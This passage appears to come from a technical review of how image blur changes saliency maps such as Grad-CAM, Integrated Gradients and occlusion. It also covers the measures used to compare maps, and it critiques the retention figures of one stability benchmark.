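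Finally, programs usually divide the map by its highest value so that the brightest point is 1. This makes maps easy to view but removes the information about how strong the evidence was.

### A 2 × 2 example

Suppose a network has final feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and two channels matter to the class "fish". The object channel responds to the fish in the top left cell and has a weight of 0.5. The background channel responds to the water in the bottom right cell and has a weight of 0.25. The other two cells are empty. The weights stay fixed, as they would in a ResNet. Suppose also that blur weakens the object channel much more than the background channel.

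| | Object cell | Background cell | Total | Object's share | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 1 and 0.25 |
| Blurred | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.95 | 53% | 1 and 0.90 |

The water's contribution fell slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, while the fish's fell by three quarters. In the rescaled map, however, the water's value rises from 0.25 to 0.90, which makes the water seem far more important than before. Rescaling also hides the drop in total evidence from 2.5 to 0.95. In a network of this type, the total is proportional to the class score, apart from a constant, so a user who saw only the rescaled maps would miss that the score for "fish" had fallen sharply.

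A small further change can move the brightest point. If the object channel's activation fell to 0.8 instead of 1, the object cell would be 0.4, below the background's 0.45. The map would then appear to jump from the fish to the water, although the activation had fallen gradually.

The example assumes that uniform blur weakens object features more than background features. This is plausible when the object's features depend on fine detail, but Joshi and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish it because they blurred only the area around the object.

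### True class or predicted class

A map for a misclassified photograph can explain either the correct label or the label the network gave. Suppose the same network has a second class, "boat", with a weight of 0.1 on the object channel and 0.6 on the background channel. The sharp photograph scores 2.5 for "fish" and 1.6 for "boat", while the blurred one scores 0.95 for "fish" and 1.18 for "boat", so blur changes the network's label from "fish" to "boat".

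| Class explained | Object's share, sharp | Object's share, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 80% | 53% |
| Boat | 25% | 8% |

The fish's share falls from 80% to 53% if we always explain the true class, and from 80% to 8% if we always explain the predicted class. Most of the larger drop comes from switching to a different class. Both figures are correct, but they can't be averaged together.

This happens with real networks. In the fish photograph from Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary network's prediction changes to "dog" at a blur of σ = 32. When they train a network to produce better maps, they always explain the true label, but after training the user chooses which class to explain. A user who doesn't know the true label can still explain the predicted class, which is also the right one for finding out why a mistake happened. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for the true and predicted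 classes on VGG-16's mistakes and found that some strange predictions looked reasonable once the map showed which part of the picture had led to them.

A Grad-CAM map for the true class can mark the right object even when the network gives that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet Grad-CAM's maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as a sign of Grad-CAM's robustness. It also means that if the "fish" map for a heavily blurred photograph still covers the fish, the map is weak evidence that the network still recognises the fish.

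The choice of class affects some saliency methods more than others. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) includes maps for a photograph of two dogs, to which a network assigned a 99.98% probability of "English springer" and 0.01% of "Border collie". A simple gradient map marked both dogs about equally for either class. Grad-CAM marked one dog for "English springer" and both for "Border collie". If blur changed the label from one breed to the other, the Grad-CAM map might change visibly while the gradient map barely changed.

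### Gradients with respect to pixels

The simplest gradient method computes, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly, without using the feature maps. Its maps have much finer detail than Grad-CAM's but are often noisy. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen point out that the gradient can be close to zero at an important pixel if the score has levelled off there.

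A plain gradient shows how changing the image would affect the score, which can differ from how the image's existing content affects it. If a classifier only added up weighted pixels, its gradient would be the same for every image, so blur could sharply lower the score without changing the map. In a real network, blur changes which units are active, which changes the gradient. But the map may still be bright on a smooth, blurred flank, because adding fine stripes there would raise the score for "zebra". A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so that the map also depends directly on what is in the image.

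The network's training also affects how stable the gradients are. Bansal and colleagues found that added noise changed the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks far less than those of ordinary networks. They didn't test blurred photographs this way. A stable map also isn't a sign of good accuracy, since adversarial training can make a network less accurate on images with defocus blur.

Integrated Gradients deals with levelled-off scores by averaging gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline image z′ without information, often a black one, and gradually fades in the photograph z. As Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) write it in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, the value for a pixel is

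IG = (z − z′) · ∫ from t = 0 to 1 of ∂F(z′ + t(z − z′)) dt,

where F is the class probability, ∂F is its gradient for that pixel, and the bracket (z − z′) is the difference in that pixel's brightness. The values over all pixels add up to F(z) − F(z′), a property called completeness. Suppose the black image has a "fish" probability of zero and blur lowers the photograph's from 0.90 to 0.40. The unscaled map then adds up to 0.40 instead of 0.90, so it shows the loss of confidence that a rescaled map hides.

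The baseline can cause changes in the map that have little to do with the network. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a value of zero, because z − z′ is zero. A dog's black nose is therefore missing from the map of a sharp photograph, even if the network relies on it. Blur mixes the nose with the surrounding fur and turns it grey, so it can appear in the map of the blurred copy. A random-noise baseline avoids this, but Xu and colleagues found that the resulting maps sometimes marked apparently irrelevant spots outside the object.

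### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and observe the effect on the output, so they need no access to the network's internals. The oldest, occlusion, slides a patch across the photograph. For each position R of the patch,

importance(R) = f(x) − f(x with R hidden),

where f is the probability of the class being explained. On a blurred photograph, f(x) may already be low. If it is 0.3, hiding a region can't lower it by more than 0.3, so the whole map is weaker before any rescaling.

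Patch size also affects the map. Bansal and colleagues ran occlusion on 224-pixel-wide images of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave an empty map because they hid too little of the ball to affect the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. Blur could cause a similar problem if the network used a small detail in the sharp photograph but needs the whole outline in the blurred one. A patch that suited the sharp photograph may then be too small for the blurred one.

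LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It then hides many random combinations of them and estimates how much each superpixel adds to the score. Blur changes the colours used for this division, so the boundaries may move even if the network's response to the object stays the same. Using the sharp photograph's superpixels for the blurred version too would prevent this.

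RISE uses random grids instead. It makes each cell of a small grid visible with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask, and multiplies the photograph by it (Sakowicz, 2022, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*). The saliency map is the average of thousands of such masks, each weighted by the class score the classifier gives the masked photograph. Sakowicz's version uses Gaussian blur only to soften the edges of the masks, so its σ does not affect the sharpness of the photograph.

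LIME and RISE both use random masks, so their maps can change from run to run. Bansal and colleagues got different LIME maps for the same photograph by changing only the random seed. An experiment on blur should therefore use the same masks for the sharp and the blurred photograph, or measure how much the sharp photograph's map varies between runs.

Grad-CAM and occlusion agree only loosely, even on unaltered photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 means they ranked the image regions identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. This was higher than the 0.17 for an older gradient method, but low enough that a shift in one kind of map may not appear in the other.

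### Blur as the fill for hidden regions

A method that hides part of an image has to put something in its place. A solid colour adds its own shapes and edges. Rosenzweig and colleagues report that once a mask covers more than 20% of the pixels with a background colour, networks label almost any image as a piece of a jigsaw puzzle or something similar. Blur could make this problem worse, because the edges of a solid patch would be the only sharp edges in a blurred photograph.

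Blurred fill avoids the hard edges. Fong and Vedaldi proposed it, alongside a constant colour and random noise, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their method learns a mask that sets how strongly to blur each pixel, up to σ = 10. It optimises the mask to lower the class probability as much as possible while blurring as little of the image as it can. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the method also needs a penalty on ragged masks, a low-resolution mask and small random shifts of the image. Without them, it could find a pattern that fools the network without hiding anything meaningful.

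A simpler way to apply a mask, used in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019), mixes the image x with a blurred copy of itself:

altered image = M · x + (1 − M) · blurred(x),

where M is 1 for pixels that stay as they are and 0 for pixels that get the full blur.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blur because it can remove information without adding any. It uses one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, which shows a person playing a flute. The network gives "flute" a probability of 0.997, and blurring only the right region lowers its confidence, although a person can still tell what the musician is holding. The mask shows how much information the network needs to recognize the flute, which may be much more than a person needs.

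Blur can also raise a class score. Rosenzweig and colleagues took eight photographs and, for the two most probable classes in each, blurred the pixels that their method had marked as most important. The class probability fell in every case except "goldfish" and "swimming trunks", where it rose. They suggest that neither class depends on fine detail. For classes like these, blurring a region is a poor test of whether the network uses it, because the colours and broad shapes remain.

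How strongly the fill is blurred also affects the map. Bansal and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's method on sharp photographs with blur radii of 5, 10 and 30. As the radius increased, the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 became sparser and noisier, while those for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 became smoother and more concentrated. One accuracy score for the maps varied about 17 times as much with the radius as with the random seed, and even more with the number of optimisation steps.

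### Blurred fill on a blurred photograph

Hiding a region by blurring it removes less detail from an already blurred photograph than from a sharp one, because when Gaussian blurs are combined, the squares of their σ values add. A blur of σ = 10 takes a region of a sharp photograph from σ = 0 to 10, but it takes a region already blurred at σ = 8 only to √(8² + 10²), or about 12.8.

The Gaussian's frequency response shows how much contrast this removes. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the contrast in the sharp photograph.

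| Stripes repeat every | Removed from a sharp photograph | Removed from a photograph blurred with σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 38 points | 28 points |
| 32 pixels | 85 points | 25 points |
| 16 pixels | almost 100 points | 0.7 points |

The last row isn't a fault of the method, because stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have almost disappeared from the blurred photograph and the network can hardly be using them. The problem is with coarse patterns, which may be all the network has left to use. In both photographs, the fill leaves the 64-pixel stripes with 62% of the contrast they had before it was applied. A network that relies mainly on such patterns would barely react when the method "hides" them. The optimisation may therefore need to cover a larger area of a blurred photograph, so the mask could spread out even if the network still relies on the same object.

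A stronger fill reduces this problem. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses a blur with σ drawn at random between 15 and 25, on images 224 pixels wide. At σ = 20, the fill removes nearly all of the contrast in the 32-pixel stripes and about 85% in the 64-pixel stripes. Colours and weak textures can survive the blur, so part of each hidden region comes from a distractor, which is a rotated, warped and recoloured copy of the same photograph.

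SEAMS searches for the smallest region that is enough to keep the network's output the same, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for a region whose removal lowers the score. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few of them, since these are enough to produce the label. The masks for a sharp photograph and its blurred copy could therefore keep different strawberries without any important change in how the network works.

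Trędowicz and colleagues caution that a SEAMS mask is sufficient only together with the fill around it. If the photograph is already blurred, it more closely resembles the blurred part of the fill, so a smaller mask may be enough to preserve the output. The mask is also optimised to preserve the output for the blurred photograph, which may be a weak or wrong prediction. Even without blur, masks optimised with different random seeds have a correlation of about 0.84, so changes of that size after blurring may be due to chance.

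### Blur as an integration path

Blur Integrated Gradients, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, replaces the fade from black with a gradual sharpening. It starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that no useful information remains, and reduces the blur step by step until it reaches the photograph itself. If L is the photograph after a Gaussian blur of scale s, where s is proportional to σ², the value for each pixel is

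BlurIG = ∫ from s = ∞ to 0 of (∂F/∂L) · (∂L/∂s) ds.

At each step, the formula multiplies the pixel's change in brightness by the gradient of the class probability with respect to that pixel. Dark pixels can now get a value, since the method doesn't use a black baseline. Gaussian blur also never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker, so the path shouldn't create features that aren't in the photograph.

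This doesn't guarantee that the network treats the blurred images as empty. Xu and colleagues looked at the last wrong label the network gave along the path before it settled on the correct class. For lemons it was most often "ping-pong ball", which has a similar shape. Over 100 classes, the last wrong label was closer in meaning to the correct one with blur than with a fade from random noise, averaging 8.6 steps away in a tree of categories compared with 9.2. The difference is small, but it supports their claim that blur is a more natural path.

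One example tests whether a saliency map shows what the network used. The network correctly labelled a carton "eggnog". Grad-CAM and ordinary Integrated Gradients marked the top of the carton, while Blur Integrated Gradients marked the printed label. The network classified containers of similar shape and colour but without the label as "water jug", so it probably relied on the print. This is a single case, and on 9,684 ImageNet photographs Grad-CAM's maps matched the boxes around the objects slightly better. However, those boxes show where the object is, and the network may have used only part of it.

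Because the method adds up contributions at every level of blur, it also shows what level of detail the network used. For a photograph of a Maltese dog, most of the contributions came between σ = 3 and σ = 0, as the last fine details appeared. For a steel arch bridge, most came between σ = 6 and σ = 3. Xu and colleagues note that dogs and bridges fill about the same share of their pictures, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference fits the idea that telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail, while a bridge can be recognized from its outline.

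We can also use these contributions to predict how a Gaussian blur will change the map. A photograph blurred with σ = 4 is one of the images on the sharp photograph's path, and blurring it further produces the blurrier images on that path. If both maps explain the same class and start from the same fully blurred image, the blurred photograph's map is therefore the sharp photograph's map without the contributions between σ = 4 and σ = 0, apart from rounding and effects at the image's borders. This removes most of the evidence for the Maltese dog, but the bridge keeps its contributions between σ = 6 and σ = 4.

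## How a change in a saliency map is measured

Blurring an image can make its saliency map spread out, fade or move to another part of the image, and every measure misses some of these changes. Researchers use the measures to check whether the map matches the one for the sharp image, whether it lies on the object, or whether it reflects what the network used.

### Three separate questions

In the 2 × 2 example, blurring reduces the fish's share of the "fish" map from 80% to 53%. The cells of that map are the exact contributions to the class score, so the new map is accurate, and the water supplies almost half of the evidence. If a program showed the user the sharp photograph's map instead, it would match the clean map perfectly and lie mostly on the fish, but it would show the wrong contributions for the blurred photograph.

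Clean-map similarity, object localisation and faithfulness are separate properties, though papers don't always distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the sharp photograph's map. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of computer-generated traffic signs, rates explanations by how much of the highlighting falls on the sign, on the premise that a good explanation mostly highlights the object. This rating falls as motion blur increases, but a lower rating means a worse explanation only if the network still relied on the sign. If the network had started to use the background, a map that stayed on the sign would have been misleading.

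Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the network. A common one hides the photograph's pixels in steps, starting with those the map scores highest, and records how quickly the class probability f falls. If x_k is the photograph x after k of L steps,

average drop = (1/L) · Σ over k from 1 to L of [ f(x) − f(x_k) ].

If a saliency map is faithful, hiding the pixels it ranks highest first causes a large average drop in the class's probability, because those pixels matter most to the classifier. If the map for a blurred photograph has moved from the fish to the water, hiding the water should lower the probability of "fish". Sharp and blurred photographs are harder to compare this way, because the blurred one starts with a lower probability and filling its hidden areas with blur changes it less.

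### Comparing two maps

The most common measure of clean-map similarity is the Pearson correlation. If a_i and b_i are the values of the two maps at position i, and ā and b̄ are their averages,

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (b_i − b̄)² ).

The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the maps differ only in overall brightness or contrast, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the 2 × 2 example, the sharp map is (2.0, 0, 0, 0.5) and the blurred one is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.45). The numerator is 0.631 and the denominator is 0.781, so r is 0.81. Most readers would call this close agreement, but the fish has lost a third of its share of the total. Almost half of the numerator comes from the two empty cells, which are dark in both maps. Large dark areas can raise the correlation between real maps in the same way.

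SSIM, the structural similarity index, was originally a measure of image quality. It compares the maps' averages, their variances s_a² and s_b², and their covariance s_ab:

SSIM = (2āb̄ + c₁)(2s_ab + c₂) / [ (ā² + b̄² + c₁)(s_a² + s_b² + c₂) ],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually calculate it in a small window around each pixel and average the results. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a benchmark for the stability of saliency maps, use windows 11 pixels wide and first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling matters a great deal. If we treat the 2 × 2 example as a single window, SSIM is 0.73 with rescaling and 0.29 without it, because the unscaled maps also differ in their total evidence.

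Spearman rank correlation replaces each value with its rank within the map and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks, so only the order of the values affects the result. In the example, the fish still ranks first and the water second, so the Spearman correlation is 1.

Top-k overlap considers only the k highest values in each map. If A_k and B_k are the sets of their positions, the Jaccard version is

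J = |A_k ∩ B_k| / |A_k ∪ B_k|.

Two sets of 100 positions with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33, so a fairly low score can still mean that half of the top positions agree. The score also depends on k, the number of top positions compared. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the top 100 of 150,528 values, or 0.07% of the map. They enlarge Grad-CAM's coarse grid, often 7 × 7, to 224 pixels, so all of the top values can come from around the centre of one cell. If a neighbouring cell becomes slightly brighter than that one, the overlap can drop to zero even though the two maps look almost the same.

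Comparing regions avoids some of this sensitivity. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, divide the original photograph into segments of similar colour and keep the same segments for the altered copy. They average the map within each segment, rank the segments, and compare the two rankings by rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ over d ≥ 1 of p^(d−1) · (number of segments that both top-d lists contain) / d.

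At the paper's setting of p = 0.9, agreement near the top counts most. Swapping the first two segments in a long ranking lowers the score by 0.10, while swapping the second and third lowers it by 0.045. The formula assumes an infinitely long ranking. If a program stops after the last of m segments, even identical rankings score only 1 − 0.9^m, which is 0.65 for ten segments but above 0.99 for fifty.

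In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compare saliency maps with a measure meant to tolerate small shifts. They average each map over 3 × 3 pixels and rescale it to sum to one. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for maps with identical distributions.

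The table applies the measures to the 2 × 2 example, without the 3 × 3 averaging. In the last column, blur reduces the fish's activation from 4 to 0.8 instead of 1, which is just enough to make the water the brightest cell.

| Measure | Activation falls to 1 | Activation falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish's share of the map (80% when sharp) | 53% | 47% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SSIM, rescaled maps | 0.73 | 0.64 |
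| SSIM, unscaled maps | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Overlap of the single brightest cell | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Values from different measures can't be ranked together. Readers can interpret a threshold such as "above 0.8 is stable" only if they know which measure was used and how the maps were scaled.

Which saliency method appears more stable can also depend on the measure. Repetto and colleagues compared maps for skin photographs before and after JPEG compression, using a ResNet-50. By SSIM, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was more stable, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.61 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. By straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, SmoothGrad was far more stable, at 9.6 compared with 25.9. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ maps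 have large bright areas, while maps with only a few bright pixels can never be far apart. If so, the distance partly measures how much of the picture each method highlights.

### Whether the map lies on the object

Object localisation requires someone to mark the object, with either a box or an exact outline. One approach turns the map into a region S by keeping every pixel above a threshold, then compares S with the object's mask B:

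overlap = |S ∩ B| / |S ∪ B|.

Whether blurring changes the overlap can depend on the threshold. In the 2 × 2 example, the rescaled values for the fish and the water are 1 and 0.25 before blurring and 1 and 0.90 after. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, it stays at 1, and with a threshold of 0.2, it stays at 0.5.

The share of weight inside the box needs no threshold:

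share = Σ of map values inside the box / Σ of all map values.

The 80% and 53% in the example are the shares of the map's weight that fall inside the box. Each should be compared with the box's share of the picture, which is the score a completely even map would get. If a box covers 60% of the photograph, a map with 60% of its weight inside locates the object no better than an even map. A box also includes some background, so weight can move from a fish to the water between its fins without leaving the box. An exact mask of the fish would show that change.

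The pointing game counts a saliency map as a hit if its brightest pixel lies on the object, and the score over many photographs is hits / (hits + misses). The measure is easy to understand and unaffected by faint clutter, but it can't distinguish the fish's 80% from its 53%, because the fish is the brightest cell in both maps. A slightly larger fall in activation, shown in the last column of the table, turns the hit into a miss.

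All three scores depend on what the network ought to look at. If the network recognises a dog from its face, an accurate map may cover only a tenth of the dog's outline. The map would then have a low overlap, although its share of weight could be close to 100%.

Entropy can measure how widely a map spreads its weight, just as it does for a network's class probabilities, and needs no marked object. If q_i is the share of the map's total at position i,

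H = −Σ q_i · log₂ q_i.

An even map over n places has the maximum entropy, log₂ n. In the example, entropy rises from 0.72 to almost 1.00 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on where the weight is, so a map with 20% on the fish and 80% on the water would have the same 0.72 bits as the sharp photograph's map. Entropy also changes with the grid size. An even map has 5.6 bits on a 7 × 7 grid and 15.6 bits after enlargement to 224 × 224.

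Some methods also produce negative values, for regions that count against the class. NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a tutorial for a Python toolkit, shifts and rescales such maps to run from 0 to 1 before calculating entropy. If the values originally ran from −1 to 1, regions with no influence end up at 0.5, and the map looks much more spread out than it is. It is better to treat positive and negative values separately, which the tutorial is also meant to do. A bug in its code makes every entropy in the published output "nan" (not a number), so its comments on how blur changes entropy have no figures to support them.

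### When the predicted class changes

In the two-class version of the example, the fish's share fell to 8% instead of 53% when the map switched to the new label, "boat". To avoid such comparisons, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare maps only for prediction-preserving pairs, in which the sharp and altered photographs get the same label. They argue that comparing maps across a changed label measures the network's sensitivity, not the explanation's fragility. They also report retention, the share of pairs that keep the same label.

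Unless photographs whose predicted label changed are filtered out, an average similarity can mix changes in the label with changes in the explanation. Repetto and colleagues measured the effect of natural image damage on all their test photographs. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin images from 91% to 77%, so the predicted label must have changed for at least 14% of them, and the average similarity doesn't show how much those photographs contributed. Explaining the true class in both maps would ensure that they explain the same class, but pairs with a changed label would still belong in a separate group, because the second map would explain a class the network rejected.

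A pair of photographs can pass the filter even when blur has affected the network's decision. For example, its probability for "fish" may have fallen from 0.99 to 0.35. A pair can also pass if the network gave both photographs the same wrong label. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also requiring that the probability not change much, though they didn't test this. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes a more gradual correction, which measures the change in the map relative to the change in the network's behaviour, including its internal responses. A large change in the map is then less of a concern if the network's responses also changed a lot.

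Sarkar and colleagues also use the pairs with changed labels. They define consistency as the median rank-biased overlap when the label stays the same. Responsiveness is how well the overlap distinguishes changed labels from unchanged ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Measuring responsiveness is sensible because a map that never changes can't be explaining the decision. But they multiply the two numbers into one score, and a map that never changed would score about 0.5, with a consistency of about 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5. The highest score in their main results is only 0.48, so it is better to look at the two numbers separately.

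### Checking the published retention rates

The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, published in April 2026, covers about 70,000 images, four networks and four saliency methods. It tests rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, higher brightness, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, but not blur. Its main retention figures are inconsistent. The averages by type of change are 30.9% for rotation, 0.1% for shifts, 0.8% for brightness, 34.5% for noise and 1.0% for JPEG, or 13.5% overall. The averages by image collection are 11.5% for CIFAR-10, 63.3% for ImageNet and 28.9% for COCO, or 34.6% overall. Both sets of averages cover the same tests, so the overall figures should agree. The ImageNet figure is also impossible, because a collection's average could be at most 40.8% even if every network reached the highest retention listed for each type of change.

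The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives separate figures for each network, which explain most of the discrepancy. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from those figures, with "under 0.1%" counted as zero.

| Collection | Published average | Rotation and noise only | All five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 27.4% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 63.3% | 63.3% | 25.3% |
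| COCO | 28.9% | 67.0% | 27.4% |

The ImageNet average covers only rotation and noise, while the averages for the other two datasets cover all five changes. When compared on the same changes, COCO's retention is slightly higher than ImageNet's, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that predictions were most stable on ImageNet. The published average for rotation, 30.9%, matches the supplement only if ImageNet is counted as zero. Including ImageNet's actual value raises the average to 49.3%.

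Some of the figures for individual networks are also hard to believe. On ImageNet, brightness changes, shifts and JPEG compression each changed more than 99.9% of the labels for every network. Yet ResNet-50 correctly labels about 46% of ImageNet-C's weather and digital images, which include brightness changes and JPEG compression. An error in processing the images seems more likely than such sensitivity. The supplement's figures also conflict with the statement that every test had at least 553 pairs, because they imply that fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs kept their labels.

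The COCO results have a further weakness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each network a new output layer for COCO's 80 classes but chose not to fine-tune the networks on COCO. If the new layer was untrained, its labels are arbitrary, and a preserved label doesn't mean the network still recognised the object.

The finding that Grad-CAM's maps were the most stable of the four methods is better supported. Under rotation and noise, the only changes with many pairs, Grad-CAM scored highest for every network on every collection. The size of its lead is less certain, because its published average on ImageNet, which combines SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-k overlap, is 0.72, while the figures in the supplement average 0.81.

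The Spearman scores also need converting before they can be compared with other studies. The benchmark rescales them from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. The published averages are consistent with the Spearman column only if it already contains rescaled values. The 0.60 for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet therefore corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21. This is weak, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe the order of importance as preserved.

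The rotation scores are lower partly because the benchmark compares maps without rotating them back into alignment. This lowers the score even when a map correctly follows a rotated dog. An off-centre blur kernel has a similar but smaller effect because it shifts the image.

### Unchanged labels leave the easier photographs

Excluding photographs whose predicted label changes under blur makes the remaining comparisons easier to interpret, but it also changes which photographs are in the average. Strong blur changes the labels of difficult photographs, such as those of small animals or breeds that look alike, so the photographs that remain show large, distinctive objects. The average similarity can then rise with stronger blur even though each photograph's map is becoming less similar to its unblurred version.

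Suppose an experiment has 100 photographs, and the published average map similarity covers only those that keep their label. Under mild blur, 90 keep their label. The 40 easy ones have a similarity of 0.9 and the 50 harder ones have 0.6, so the average is 0.73. Under strong blur, only the 40 easy ones keep their label. Their similarity has dropped to 0.8, but the published average would rise from 0.73 to 0.80 because the harder photographs are no longer counted.

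Reporting retention next to each average shows readers this problem but doesn't correct it. A better comparison uses only the photographs that keep their label at every blur strength. In the example, the average for these photographs falls from 0.9 to 0.8. This result applies only to easy photographs, so the others need separate figures.

Averaging similarity only over photographs that keep their label after blurring can make comparisons between networks misleading. A network that is more robust to blur keeps its label on harder photographs, whose maps may change more, so its average similarity can be lower than that of a less robust one. Comparing the two networks only on photographs where both keep their labels avoids this. Comparisons between saliency methods on one network are safer, because the label doesn't depend on the method, so every method is tested on the same pairs of sharp and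 blurred photographs.

### How much maps vary between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture, training images and accuracy can still produce different maps for the same photograph. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so each run ends with a somewhat different network. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this by training 30 networks of each kind. For each photograph, they calculated the average map μ and the standard deviation σ at every pixel (here σ has nothing to do with blur), and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

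signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

A value below 1 means that the variation between runs is larger than what the maps have in common. Only Grad-CAM on the last layers was usually above 1. Plain gradients ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution, ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. On ImageNette, LIME came close to 1 and Integrated Gradients reached at most 0.73.

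When two networks are trained separately, the noise in their maps is unrelated, so the maps share only μ and their cosine similarity is about SNR² / (1 + SNR²), where SNR is the ratio above. Cosine similarity is like the Pearson correlation but without first subtracting each map's average, which usually makes it higher for maps with no negative values.

| Grad-CAM, last layers | ImageNette: ratio | Expected similarity | CIFAR-10: ratio | Expected similarity |
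|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.36 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 1.37 | 0.65 |

When one trained network processes a photograph and its blurred copy, the weights are the same both times and Grad-CAM has no random steps, so any difference between the maps comes from the blur. But a network from another training run might react differently. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that separately trained models could disagree even on whether a feature counted for or against the same prediction. If blur shifts one network's map from a fish to the water, that is therefore weak evidence about the architecture in general.

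Variation between runs matters more when comparing an ordinary network with one trained on blurred photographs. If their maps for a sharp ImageNette photograph have a cosine similarity of 0.85, training on blur may have had no effect, because two ordinary ResNet-18s would differ by as much. Fine-tuned networks probably vary less, since they start from the same trained weights, but some variation remains. When Woerl and colleagues gave all their ResNet-18s the same starting weights, the ratio for plain gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83.

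Averaging the maps of many networks reduces the noise, and with 30 networks it raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The average map is useful for finding which parts of a picture generally help to identify a fish. It is less useful for checking one network's answer, because it describes a group of networks and the user has only one of them. To test a training method, a researcher should train several networks with it and several without, and check whether the maps differ more between the two groups than within each.

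## What happens to saliency maps when images are blurred

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct measurements, comparing Grad-CAM maps for sharp photographs with maps for blurred copies. The maps became less alike as σ increased, and fine-tuning the network on blurred photographs did little to restore the similarity. The 2022 study used convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Later research covers newer networks, but most of it either tests changes other than blur or shows example maps without measuring how much they changed.

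### Three tasks under Gaussian blur

| Task | Photographs | Network | Share used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of ten objects | ImageNette, 13,395 | Inception v3 | 30% |
| Name the camera wearer's activity | NTCIR-12, 44,902 | Inception v3 | 20% |
| Write a caption | COCO, 123,287 | Inception v3 with a language network | 33% |

NTCIR-12 contains photographs that wearable cameras took automatically as people went about their day, with labels such as "biking" or "watching TV". Zhang and colleagues chose it as a realistic case because such cameras often blur pictures by accident and their owners may blur them on purpose for privacy. The experiment itself used artificial blur. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the last two blocks of Inception v3, plus the language network for captions.

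They scored the two classification tasks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which works better than accuracy when some classes are much more common than others. They scored captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences match captions written by people. They measured clean-map similarity as the Pearson correlation between each map and the ordinary network's map for the sharp photograph.

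The σ values look large because the ImageNette photographs were scaled to a maximum of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels before blurring. In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, σ = 16 leaves about as much detail as a thumbnail 33 pixels wide, a blur between the third and fourth severities of defocus in ImageNet-C. At σ = 32, the remaining detail is about that of a thumbnail 16 pixels wide, less than ImageNet-C's strongest defocus leaves.

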